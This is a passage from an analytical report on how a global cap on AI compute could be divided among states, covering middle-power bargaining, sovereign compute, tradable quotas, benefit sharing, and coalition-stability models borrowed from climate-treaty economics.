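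A vote would be worth much more in a compute treaty than in either forum. In MIRI's draft agreement, only the United States and China would at first sit on the council that can limit chip production. Without a vote, a lagging state could lose even a generous quota at the next revision. If the council needed broad agreement, a vote would let even a state with a small quota block a change. Leading states would give up no compute by sharing votes, but countries with little at stake in the industry could then delay urgent decisions. A council might therefore give every region a vote on quotas but let a smaller group make emergency changes to the training threshold.

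### What middle powers can bargain with

Middle powers make many of the same requests, but several also control something the leading states need, and a cap would change its value.

| Party | What others need from it | Effect of a cap |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML; a market of 450 million people | ASML sells fewer machines, but a limit on chip production depends on Dutch cooperation |
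| Gulf states | Energy, capital and fast construction | Energy is worth less if companies cannot add chips |
| India | A very large market and many engineers | The market keeps its value |
| Japan | Chip-making machines and materials | Same as for ASML |
| South Korea | Memory chips | Manufacturers sell less, but inspectors could use memory sales to check chip counts |
| Canada | Cheap power and a cool climate | Same as for the Gulf states |

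The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, and one American company, Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Countries with these chokepoints have the most to offer a treaty, since a few governments could stop most new production of AI chips. So far the Netherlands and Japan have mainly used this power alongside the United States, by restricting sales of chipmaking machines to China.

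### Building sovereign compute

One strategy is to build compute at home under domestic control. Canada's government budgeted C$2 billion for this in 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply over 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and largest companies. Japan is paying a new company, Rapidus, to make advanced chips at home.

Delay is often a bigger obstacle than money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime value of the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that it depends most on how long the site takes to start operating. A year's delay costs an American site about $550 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Their estimates of the time from project approval to running chips vary widely.

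| Country | Months to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

At the American rate of loss, the 18-month gap between Germany and the United States would cost a German project roughly $800 million. The estimates are uncertain because projects vary a lot within each country and companies publish little of the data. The order of the countries is more reliable than the exact figures.

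Europe's official programme is even slower. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its planned "AI gigafactories", and a year later no construction had begun. France and Australia plan gigawatt-scale sites, but these will at best match what the leading companies built years earlier. In India, the American company Colt opened a 100-megawatt data centre six years after buying the land in Mumbai. If India shortened its usual timeline by a year, it would rise from fifth to second in the model's ranking.

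The Gulf states build quickly but depend on foreign chips and on peace. In the model, a prolonged war in the region would drop the Emirates from first to sixth place. Their chip imports also depend on an approval that Washington can change.

Delay would matter even more if governments were negotiating a cap. A country that took 42 months to build a data centre could not add capacity in time for an announced base year, whereas American and Emirati companies could finish new sites in about two years. Under grandfathering, Germany would lose quota because its grid connections are slow. Governments in the middle of a sovereign building programme also have something to lose, so they may resist any cap until the programme is finished.

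### Joining an American-led coalition

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies combine their land, power, capital and supply chains in a compute coalition. Members would speed up approvals for one another's investments, coordinate industrial policy on critical minerals, do joint research on AI safety and agree on standards for reporting incidents. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to fix permits and grid connections rather than subsidize an already lucrative industry.

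One existing group, Pax Silica, does some of this. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, critical minerals and AI infrastructure. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign its non-binding declaration. Tanner and colleagues report that ten more partners, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The first planned grants, of $1 million to $50 million each, are for a system to track and speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama. Members can expect more reliable trade, but the initiative does not promise them a specific amount of compute.

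The coalition strategy suits suppliers such as Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies earn more as the American industry grows. It suits buyers less well, because they might host more American-owned data centres and still have no right to use them. Middle powers could ask for a guaranteed share of each new site's computing time in return for land and power, but only while companies are still looking for sites.

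States can join both Pax Silica and WAICO, since neither group requires members to leave the other. Kazakhstan became a Pax Silica partner in June 2026 and a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. Smaller states have good reason to do the same. But if a treaty divided quotas between an American and a Chinese bloc, as a naval-style ratio might, they would probably have to choose one.

### Acting as a bloc

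Chatham House recommends that countries outside the two superpowers form their own compute coalitions to reduce their dependence. It cites the EU's AI Continent Action Plan and a Brazilian programme that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. It also mentions an African initiative to build models in African languages and charge for services in local currencies, which would protect customers from swings in the dollar.

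Pooling suits compute because few countries can keep a large cluster busy on their own. If every country outside the United States and China pooled its compute, the bloc would have 18 units, nearly twice as many as China and a quarter as many as the United States. But American companies own some of those chips, Chinese companies rent others in Malaysia, and the owners would have no obligation to share. The compute these governments control must be far smaller.

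A bloc of suppliers would have more influence than a bloc of users. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could together halt nearly all production of leading AI chips, and a treaty that limited production would rely on their factories and customs officers. Under MIRI's draft, they would help enforce the limits without a seat on the council that gave the orders. They could demand seats in return for cooperating, and perhaps guaranteed access for smaller states.

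Such a bloc would be hard to hold together. South Korean and Taiwanese companies depend on American customers, and both countries rely on the United States for defence. The suppliers also want high chip sales, while India and the African Union want cheap chips, so it would be easier to agree on a demand for votes than on one about quantity. Chatham House thinks the UN process is most likely to succeed at technical work, such as common terms, risk categories and incident reports. Costa Rica suggested in Geneva that countries agree on a minimum version of these by 2027.

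### No joint demand for a share of a cap

In their main joint statements, governments have asked for more access to AI, not for a share of a global cap. The New Delhi declaration mentions neither a cap nor a quota. The Secretary-General has proposed a minimum, with no upper limit on anyone. An individual government may have suggested quotas in one of the more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva dialogue, but quotas have not become a common position of the Global South or of the middle powers.

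Lagging states would still care how a cap was divided. India pressed its claim to equal emission rights when other countries were already discussing limits. No government now faces a binding global limit on compute, and asking for a share would mean accepting one. A lagging state does better to ask for chips now and argue about shares if a treaty becomes likely.

The Geneva submissions also suggest that governments and advocates of a cap have different priorities. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. But interest in safety is growing. Xi called in his speech for keeping AI under human control, and some participants in a later expert discussion thought that the UN's scientific panel had widened the debate beyond capacity.

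### Why more compute conflicts with a cap

Governments and companies have already announced more spending than a cap at today's level would allow. The table below converts the announcements into units, assuming all the money buys H100s at 2025 prices.

| Plan | Announced sum | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American companies, 2026 | $725 billion | 136 |
| Chinese data-centre network, over five years | $295 billion | 55 |
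| European Union AI investment | €200 billion (about $230 billion) | 43 |
| India, around the New Delhi summit | $200 billion | 37 |
| African AI fund | $60 billion | 11 |

The first two sums come from The Business Times, and the European and African ones from the Secretary-General's report. The Indian figure, probably mostly investment pledges, comes from Nolan (2026), *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Together the plans would pay for about 280 units. That overstates the chips they will buy, because some of the money is for buildings and power, the plans may overlap, and part of the funding may never appear. Newer chips, however, give more compute for the same price. Even half the total would exceed a cap of 100 units, without counting existing chips.

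A government that signed such a cap would have to cancel projects it had promised its voters. India could build its 37 units only if other states switched off the same amount. Unless the total could grow, the United States could not build at all without exceeding its share under any rule. The fairness arguments for equal shares and CBDR would favour India, but they do not reduce the number of chips the plans involve.

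The smallest claims mostly avoid this conflict. The leading states could grant every country the minimum of 1,000 H100s at little loss to themselves, and even 10,000 each would use only 11 units. In the Secretary-General's report, countries in the lowest tiers would mainly adapt existing models, which a low training threshold would not restrict.

Guaranteed access to foreign data centres can also fit under a cap, since it requires no additional chips. The treaty would have to stop hosts from withdrawing that access, a protection Think7 proposed.

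If the parties raised the cap over time, lagging states could have first claim on the increase. If the cap rose from 100 units to 110 and India and the African Union received all 10 additional units, their combined compute would go from 3 units to 13 without any other state having to reduce its own. The leading states would still object to a freeze on their compute, especially if China or the United States suspected the other of cheating.

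The middle powers' coalition would be harder to fit into a treaty. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want to shift the balance of compute towards democracies without speeding up the total buildout. A global cap could in principle hold the total steady during that shift, but China would have to agree to a falling share and has little reason to.

Countries that want to train frontier models at home could not do so under a strict training threshold. The Secretary-General's report treats tier 4, where countries train large models, as the highest tier, and a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would close it to every newcomer. South Korea or France would have to abandon any national frontier model above that threshold, however many chips its quota allowed.

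## Tradable quotas and compensation

Equal shares per person would give India 18 units of compute and the United States 4, though India runs only 2 and the United States runs 72. If a treaty let states trade their quotas, American companies could keep their chips running by paying countries with quota to spare. The allocation rule would then determine which countries receive money, but buyers and sellers would decide where the compute runs.

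### A worked example with one price

Suppose states trade permits to run one H100-equivalent for a year, at $3,000 each. Bornstein and Bedi value an H100 at $30,000, or $7,500 a year if the chip lasts four years, so a permit would add 40 percent to the chip's annual cost. A unit in the worked example is about 171,000 H100-equivalents, so permits for one unit would cost $513 million a year. If every party kept using as much compute as it does today, the parties would trade as follows.

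| Party | Quota (units) | Compute used after trade (units) | Trade (units) | Money per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 72 | Buys 68 | Pays $34.9 billion |
| China | 17 | 10 | Sells 7 | Receives $3.6 billion |
| European Union | 5 | 5 | None | None |
| India | 18 | 2 | Sells 16 | Receives $8.2 billion |
| African Union | 19 | 1 | Sells 18 | Receives $9.2 billion |
| Everyone else | 37 | 10 | Sells 27 | Receives $13.9 billion |

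The American payment would equal about 5 percent of the $725 billion that the leading American companies planned to spend in 2026. India would receive more in one year than the Montreal Protocol's fund has budgeted in total since 1991. Malawi, which has almost no AI chips, would get about $140 million, roughly 1 percent of its GDP.

The permit price is a guess, and the rest of the last column depends on it. Demand for compute is growing fast, so a cap at today's level would probably push the price up. At $30,000 a permit, the United States would pay about $349 billion a year, a little over 1 percent of its GDP. If nobody expected to reach the cap, permits would be worth almost nothing.

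Trade also increases the total compute used. Without it, the United States would use only its 4 units, the other parties would use no more than they do now, and the world total would be 32. With trade, the total would be 100. Critics of Kyoto's "hot air" complained about the same effect. Negotiators who want a cap to reduce danger should therefore set it on the assumption that every unit will be used.

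### Why the first division might not matter

In 1972 the economist W. David Montgomery proved that, in an ideal market for pollution licences, the licences end up with the same users however the government first hands them out. Bornstein and Bedi's model of AI companies can be used to show why, although they built it for another purpose. A company starts with permits for F FLOP, uses x and sells the rest at a price b. Running a FLOP costs a, and the company's losses from poor model performance shrink as 1/x^k. Its payoff is

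u = −x^(−k) − ax + b(F − x)

and the amount of compute that makes this as large as possible is

x* = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

The amount of compute the company uses does not depend on F, its initial permit allocation. With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, the company uses 7.1 FLOP. If it started with permits for 10, it sells 2.9, and if it started with permits for 5, it buys 2.1. A larger allocation makes the company richer but does not change how much compute it uses, because every FLOP it runs uses up a permit that it could have sold.

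The same reasoning applies to the six parties. Under grandfathering, the United States would use 72 units and pay nothing. Under the ability-to-pay formula, it would still use 72 units but pay $36.4 billion, and India would receive $12.3 billion. Governments would bargain over money, which they can divide more finely than data centres.

However, the result holds only if each trader takes the price as given, will deal with anyone, and cares only about what its own chips earn. In the example, the United States is the only buyer. If its government bought on behalf of every American company, it could offer very little, because the sellers have no other use for most of their quota. At $300 a permit, it would pay $3.5 billion. The sellers could also organise. If India and the African Union, which hold half of the spare units, refused to sell, the United States would have to switch off 34 units.

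The economist Robert Hahn showed in 1984 that when one trader is large enough to move the price, the initial allocation affects who uses the permits. That trader has a reason to distort the market unless it starts with exactly what it would end up using. For the United States that means 72 units, so grandfathering is more efficient in a market with one dominant buyer. A better remedy would be for the treaty body to auction permits to companies and pass the proceeds to the states whose quota it sold. Even then, a rich company might buy permits to keep them from a smaller rival.

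States may also refuse to sell to their rivals. If China left its 7 spare units idle, the United States could use at most 65. Both governments already give up trade for strategic reasons, as they did with Nvidia's H200 chip.

The price a buyer and seller agree on leaves out the sale's effect on other countries' security. If India sold 16 units to American companies, both sides would gain, but China would face a stronger rival after a sale it had no part in. China could pay India to leave the units unused, and the price would then depend on how much China and the United States feared each other.

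A treaty that aims at a military balance would therefore have to limit purchases. Suppose it capped American use at 55 units to keep a 2 to 1 ratio with China. The United States could then buy 51 units for $26.2 billion, and 17 spare units would have no American buyer. India and the African Union would lose some of their income to protect a balance between two richer countries.

### Permit schemes for companies

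Most published schemes divide permits among companies. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, Christoph proposes capping the compute developers use for high-stakes training runs. A regulator would identify these runs by compute thresholds and other signs of capability. Developers would buy permits at auction and could trade them, and the regulator would enforce the scheme with random audits and rising penalties.

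The permits are risk-weighted. Independent evaluators would judge a developer's safeguards, and their findings would set a multiplier on the number of permits the developer needs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need permits for 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a multiplier of 0.8 and 1.5 × 10²⁶ at a multiplier of 1.5. This rewards spending on safety, but it also makes total compute depend on the evaluators' findings as well as the cap. If the cap were 10²⁷ FLOP and every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, they could together use 1.25 × 10²⁷.

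Christoph would spend the auction revenue on audits, evaluation and safety research in countries that lack the capacity for them. If frontier training took 30 of the 100 units and permits cost $3,000, the auction would raise about $15 billion a year, five times the largest sum proposed for the UN's Global Fund for AI. But his article has no rule for dividing the cap or the revenue among states, and leaves open whose regulator would run the auction. If an American agency ran it, poorer countries would depend on Congress for their money, whereas with national quotas they could sell their own share.

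Bornstein and Bedi's energy-saving scheme caps the compute used to run models and exempts training, so as a safety measure it would miss the activity that worries treaty advocates most. Companies could also save unused permits for later years, which makes sense for energy but would be dangerous in a cap on frontier training. A company that received 10 units a year and saved them all for three years could use 40 in the fourth.

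Free permits are meant to prevent "AI leakage", in which companies move to countries without a cap. Carbon markets give away permits for the same reason. A treaty that covered every state with large data centres would largely remove this danger and the case for free permits. Free permits would also raise no revenue for compensation. If running models took 70 units, companies would receive permits worth about $36 billion a year, most of which would go to American firms.

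According to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox, governments in the AI Futures Project's plan use compute cap-and-trade to hold growth to one doubling a year and spend the proceeds on a citizens' dividend. By then, only 8 percent of Americans in the scenario still have jobs. An American dividend would not compensate Indians whose work American models had replaced.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect income to shift towards the owners of chips and robots as AI takes over more work, so that only policies aimed at that income would reduce inequality for long. In their model, the returns on foreign-owned capital leave the country, as they would from most lagging states. A tradable quota would give those states something to charge the foreign owners for.

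### Paying with access

Leading states could also compensate other states in kind. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides what leading states could share into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money.

Development resources include compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. States could pool chips and share time on them, as European governments pool money for particle physics at CERN, or they could subsidise cloud computing for developers in poor countries. Each resource is much less useful without the others. Chips, for example, are of little use to a country whose engineers have left, and Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

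Access to finished systems is cheaper to provide because the recipient does not have to develop anything, but it can still be expensive for users. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, or $240 a year, which is at least a fifth of average yearly income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, although customers in rich countries might hide their location to get the lower price. Governments have provided very little help so far. The US export credit agency approved less than $8 million of financing for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

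Money is the most flexible form of compensation, since the recipient can spend it on AI or on clinics. Companies could promise part of any extraordinary profits, or a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends abroad.

Under a territorial cap, the choice also affects whose quota is used and how much control the giver keeps.

| What a state shares | Whose quota it uses | Can the giver withdraw it? | Could it help train a dangerous model? |
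|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The recipient's | Not easily | Yes, in large enough numbers |
| Cloud computing time | The host's | Yes | Only if the host fails to check |
| Use of a model online | The host's | Yes | Not directly, but people could misuse the model |
| Published model weights | The recipient's | No | Yes, through further training |
| Money | None until the recipient buys compute | Not once paid | Only if it buys chips |

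Chips and published weights give the recipient independence but are the hardest to make safe. Cloud time and online models are easier to police because the giver can cut off access. Money avoids most of this conflict between independence and safety, although the giver can still stop the next payment.

### Restraint in exchange for technology

Leading states may have selfish reasons to share. Justen (2024) argues in *Sharing the AI Windfall* that the United States could use AI benefits to persuade other governments to accept safety rules. Allies might get monitored access to unreleased American models in return for stopping the spread of dangerous systems at home. Dennis and colleagues add that a state has less reason to race if it can count on a share of the winner's gains.

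Justen distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. Giving a country a medical model or a cash grant hardly changes the balance of power, but giving it a frontier model's weights, or a veto over how the United States uses its most advanced systems, would change it a great deal. He thinks benefits alone might not persuade China to stop developing frontier AI, since it could be left with little in return if the United States later broke its promise. India has no frontier programme on China's scale to give up, so it might accept much less.

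Paying countries for restraint can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to stop. Justen warns that if the United States paid countries to slow their AI programmes, some would speed them up first to get a better offer. This is a good argument for paying by a fixed formula, such as equal shares per person, under which building another data centre would not raise India's quota.

The usual model for such a bargain is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. It grandfathered five countries by counting as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The others promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed states that could supply it to help. The nuclear powers also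 promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Almost every state joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. It is hard to know how much the offer of civilian nuclear technology contributed to the treaty's success, because many members had other reasons not to build the bomb, such as its cost or American protection.

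The bargain would also be harder to strike for AI. A country can have nuclear electricity without a bomb, but an AI model that companies want for research and software may be able to help design a weapon too. States that gave up frontier training would lose commercial as well as military benefits, so they would want more in return.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that an international agency set safety standards and that its members export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that meet them. He thinks the threat of withholding chips would work because they go out of date too quickly for any country to stockpile them. The scheme would need the active support of only the few states that control the chip supply chain.

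Belfield acknowledges that critics could say his agreement, like the nuclear treaty, unfairly divides countries into those that may hold a dangerous technology and those that may not. He replies that China would at least have a way to regain access, whereas the export controls of 2024 offered none. That reply is weaker now that Washington allows some sales without such an agreement. His scheme also gives poor countries only permission to buy chips, so Malawi could meet every standard and still be unable to afford any.

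Vague promises would not fill that gap. A draft treaty discussed in the forum thread *International treaty for global compute caps* would have states "collaborate in good-faith" to distribute the benefits of safe AI, but it sets no sum or date. Even so, one commenter worried that the clause might deter some countries. Lagging states would have reason to discount it, since the nuclear powers promised more than fifty years ago to negotiate disarmament in good faith and still have their arsenals.

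### Whether the payments would arrive, and what they would do

Developed countries have promised poorer ones money in return for cooperation before. At Copenhagen in 2009, they said they would raise $100 billion a year for climate action in developing countries by 2020. The OECD counted about $83 billion in 2020, and the total first passed $100 billion in 2022. Roughly two-thirds of the public money that year came as loans. In 2024 developed countries promised to lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035, far below the $1.3 trillion developing countries had wanted.

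Permit sales are less exposed to this problem, because an American company could not lawfully run its chips until it had paid for the permits. Other forms of sharing lack this built-in enforcement and need a substitute. Justen suggests phased, reversible steps, or deposits with a neutral party that a state would lose if it broke the agreement. He also concedes that a country with a decisive lead in AI might one day be able to break almost any promise with few consequences. Lagging states should therefore prefer money now to a share of profits later.

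Dependence is a related worry. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that plans around shared AI and then loses it could be worse off than if it had never been offered access. Conditions on access, such as a duty to use only the provider's cloud, can also do damage. Splitting access among several hosts would help here too.

Selling quota partly reverses the dependence. If India refused to renew its 16 units, American companies would have to switch off about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. They would presumably ask for long contracts. India would be unwise to agree, because if its compute grew at the world rate, it would need all 18 units itself in under two years.

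Safety is the hardest of these problems with sharing chips. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Justen notes that the American Atoms for Peace programme may also have helped nuclear weapons spread. Sharing chips carries a similar risk, since even a small cluster can reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Dennis and colleagues cite some research suggesting that sharing technology can also make a race more likely, because a state that has nearly caught up has more reason to compete.

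Leading states could reduce this danger without refusing to share. Cloud companies could check whether customers were training large models, and hosts could offer models a generation or more behind the frontier. Belfield suggests exporting chips with built-in limits on how fast they can exchange data, which, like slow cables, would confine them to running models. None of these measures would help much once a developer had published a powerful model's weights, so publishing weights deserves the most caution.

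A yearly vote to send $35 billion abroad would probably fail in the legislatures of rich countries. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries gave more than the UN's target of 0.7 percent of national income in foreign aid, and the United States closed its main aid agency in 2025. Permit purchases would not need such a vote, since companies would pay the sellers directly and pass some of the cost on to customers, many of them outside the United States.

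But senators would still have to approve the treaty, and opponents could easily calculate its cost. They would probably first attack the $3.6 billion a year going to China. Barring trade between the two powers would remove that payment but leave the United States with 7 fewer units. A less one-sided division of quotas would reduce the whole transfer. If quotas were set at the average of the allocations under grandfathering, equal shares per person and ability to pay, the United States would start with 26 units and pay $23.6 billion a year in total, including about $1.5 billion to China.

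## Whether any rule would bring in both leading and lagging states

Under a quota treaty, the United States would pay for permits, and the cap would also stop American companies from adding chips. Each government would face its own losses and would join only if it expected to do at least as well under the treaty as without it. Economists call this condition a participation constraint.

### A test for each state

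Let q be a state's quota, o the compute it would have outside the treaty, and v the value it places on a unit of compute. R is what the state gains because the treaty lowers the risk from AI, after paying its share of the inspections. T is any payment or benefit it receives, and is negative if the state pays others. The state joins if

R + T ≥ v × (o − q)

Suppose that without a treaty every party would double its compute, which takes about seven months at the present growth rate, and that the treaty caps the world total at today's 100 units. Under grandfathering, the United States would have 72 units instead of 144. Unless it were paid to join, it would have to value the lower risk at least as much as the 72 units it gave up. India would have 2 units instead of 4, so it would have to value the lower risk at least as much as 2 units. The table repeats the calculation for each rule. A zero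 means that the party's quota is at least as large as the compute it would have had without the treaty.

| Allocation rule | United States | China | European Union | India | African Union | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 72 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 units each for India and the African Union, the rest grandfathered | 79 | 11 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| US–China ratio of 2 to 1, others as today | 89 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
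| US–China parity, others as today | 103 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Equal per person, with trade | 106 | 6.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of grandfathering, equal per person and ability to pay | 118 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal per person | 140 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ability to pay | 143 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal per state | 143.5 | 19.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The row with trade assumes that every party keeps running today's compute and that each unit is worth twice as much to its user as its permits cost. Under contraction and convergence, the parties would move from the grandfathering row to the equal-per-person row over the agreed period.

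The world gives up the same 100 units of growth under every rule, so the choice of rule only determines who bears the loss. The United States loses at least 72 units, and would lose less only if it received more than its present share. Trade reduces the American loss because American companies value compute more than they pay for permits, but the United States still loses more under equal shares with trade than under grandfathering.

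The zeros for India and the African Union are less impressive than they look, because quota beyond the compute these two would have used anyway benefits them only if they can sell it or find the money for chips.

In the row with trade, a unit is worth about $1 billion a year. At that value, to accept the treaty, the United States would have to value the lower risk at about $74 billion a year under grandfathering and $144 billion under equal shares per person, or roughly 0.25 and 0.5 percent of its GDP. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost the country a year's GDP. The United States should then accept even equal shares if the treaty cut the yearly chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is half a percentage point a year.

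A government that believed this estimate and trusted the treaty to remove the danger could sign under any rule in the table. Other governments could still refuse because they doubted the estimate or wanted to use compute to stay ahead of a rival. If that strategic value made a unit of compute worth ten times as much, equal shares would cost the United States 5 percent of GDP.

The test also gets harder to pass over time. After a year of 3.3-fold growth, the United States would have 238 units outside the treaty, so under grandfathering it would have to value lower risk at 166 units to want to stay. Under partial grandfathering, India's 6.8 units would roughly match what it could have had outside the treaty after one year and fall well short after two. States could therefore all accept a fixed cap when they sign and regret it a year later.

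### Why large climate coalitions achieve little

A state that stays out of a treaty still benefits when others hold back, so it gains from joining only the extra risk reduction that its own membership brings. The African Union has 1 of the world's 100 units, so its signature would change the risk very little. The United States has a much stronger reason to join, because a treaty without it would be nearly worthless.

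Climate economists have studied this problem since the early 1990s. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used two models of treaties that no third party can enforce, so members must want to stay in them. The first solves jointly for how many countries sign, what they agree to and how the others respond. In the second, countries deal with each other repeatedly and can punish one another, but only in ways they would not later prefer to negotiate away. In both models, a treaty improved little on having none when many countries shared the problem.

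Suppose, for example, that ten identical countries can each cut their emissions. Each unit cut anywhere is worth 1 to every country, and cutting e units costs a country e²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. If n countries sign a treaty and choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, each cuts n units.

| Members | Cut by each member | Total cuts, all ten countries | Payoff to a member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
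|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | – | – |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

Without a treaty, each country's payoff is 9.5. All ten would be far better off in a full treaty, but any one of them would do even better by leaving while the other nine stayed in. A treaty is stable only if it has three or fewer members, and it then adds at most 6 units to the 10 that countries would have cut anyway.

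A less ambitious treaty can hold more members. Suppose the members cut only 35 percent of what would be best for the group. With ten members, each cuts 3.5 units, and if one leaves, the other nine lower their cuts to 3.15 units each. Staying is then very slightly better than leaving, and total cuts are 35 units, more than twice what the treaty of three achieves. *The Role of Emissions Trading and Permit Allocation in International Climate Agreements* (Jakob, Lessmann and Wildgrube, 2014) describes such treaties as "broad but shallow", unlike the "narrow but deep" ones that earlier studies predicted.

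A shallow compute treaty would have a high cap. With a cap of 128 units, 28 percent more than the world runs today, every party except the United States could double its compute while the United States stayed at 72. Only the United States would give anything up, and its lead would fall from 7.2 times China's compute to 3.6 times. A cap of 200 would require nothing of any party and would not slow the next doubling of world compute.

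### Simulated coalitions under pragmatic and equitable rules

Real countries differ much more than the ten in the example, and differences create opportunities for trade. *Permit trading and stability of international climate agreements* (Altamirano-Cabrera and Finus, 2006) simulates coalitions among 12 world regions, using estimates of each region's costs and benefits from cutting emissions. It tests seven ways of distributing tradable permits. Two "pragmatic" methods require the same percentage cut from every member, measured against either past emissions or those expected without a treaty. The other five, called "equitable", include equal shares per person and shares based on ability to pay.

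Permit trading could bring in more members and make agreements more successful, though Jakob and colleagues describe the improvements in coalition size and total cuts as modest. Pragmatic schemes did better than equitable ones, probably because equitable schemes make the largest emitters pay the most (see the table of rules), and those emitters can avoid paying by staying out. Countries that would gain a large surplus of permits want to join, but they have nobody to sell to if the buyers stay out.

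Jakob and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion with a different model, in which northern countries value climate protection highly and southern countries can cut emissions cheaply. Only members may trade permits, and each member's obligation comes from a rule that nobody can renegotiate, such as a scientific target. A northern country joins if the permit price is no higher than the value it places on a tonne of cuts. A southern country joins if the price is high enough to cover the cost of cutting more than it would alone.

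Suppose each tonne cut is worth 4 to a northern country and 1 to a southern one, each further tonne costs the southern country 1 more than the last, and the rule requires the southern country to cut 2 tonnes. The southern country joins at any price of 3 or more and the northern countries join at any price up to 4, so any price from 3 to 4 brings in both. If the rule required the southern country to cut more than 2.5 tonnes, no price would bring in both. With well-chosen obligations, every country in the model joins, although total cuts still fall short of the best outcome. Jakob and colleagues warn that those obligations may conflict with equal shares per person or with historical responsibility.

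Several assumptions behind these results fail for AI. One dangerous AI model could undo everyone else's restraint, whereas one country's emissions could not. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China deal without wider enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. A small coalition is therefore worth less than in the climate models, and its members have more reason to care who stays out.

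The climate models also assume that outsiders can carry on as before. For AI, a coalition that included the chip makers could stop outsiders' compute from growing, so they would lose something by free-riding. That makes a large coalition easier to hold together. Rivalry, which the climate models leave out, makes it harder.

The advantage of pragmatic rules probably carries over to compute, and may be larger there, since rivalry gives the leader another reason to reject rules that favour its rival. Barrett's pessimism carries over less well because it depends on large numbers of states, whereas here two states have 82 of the 100 units. Both know that either could wreck a treaty by refusing to join.

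### A leader that expects to win

The United States might accept the danger of a race if it thought it would win. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on hardware safeguards for AI chips, put this choice into a simple model of two rivals. They value the present balance of power, kept safe by an agreement, at 1. U is the value of winning the race, p the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe for both, and w a state's chance of winning. Losing is worth nothing. A state prefers the agreement if

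U × (1 − p) × w < 1

Aarne and Petrie's main example uses U = 1.5 and p = 10 percent. They support their value of p with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise the survey's 5 percent to 10 because a race without any coordination should be more dangerous.

They argue that a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might still join. But with their example values, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, so the leader would narrowly refuse. It would join only if it put the chance of catastrophe above 17 percent. The next table gives that minimum for other cases.

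| Chance of winning the race | Winning worth 1.5 | Winning worth 2 | Winning worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 80% | 17% | 38% | 69% |
| 95% | 30% | 47% | 74% |

Aarne and Petrie think a state could value winning at 2 to 10 if it wanted as much territory and wealth as it could get, and at close to 1 if it mainly wanted to keep what it had. So whether any rule would bring in both leading and lagging states depends heavily on how ambitious the leading state is, which outsiders can hardly measure.

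In the top row, a state with a 20 percent chance of winning would join at any of these values. This supports a claim by a co-author of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed US–China deal, that the party falling behind has more reason to want an agreement. The critical essay on *AI 2040* replies that China may not see itself as falling behind. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and lists industries where China leads, including batteries, robots and electricity production. The Plan A co-author conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it expected to catch up, but added that the United States would then have more.

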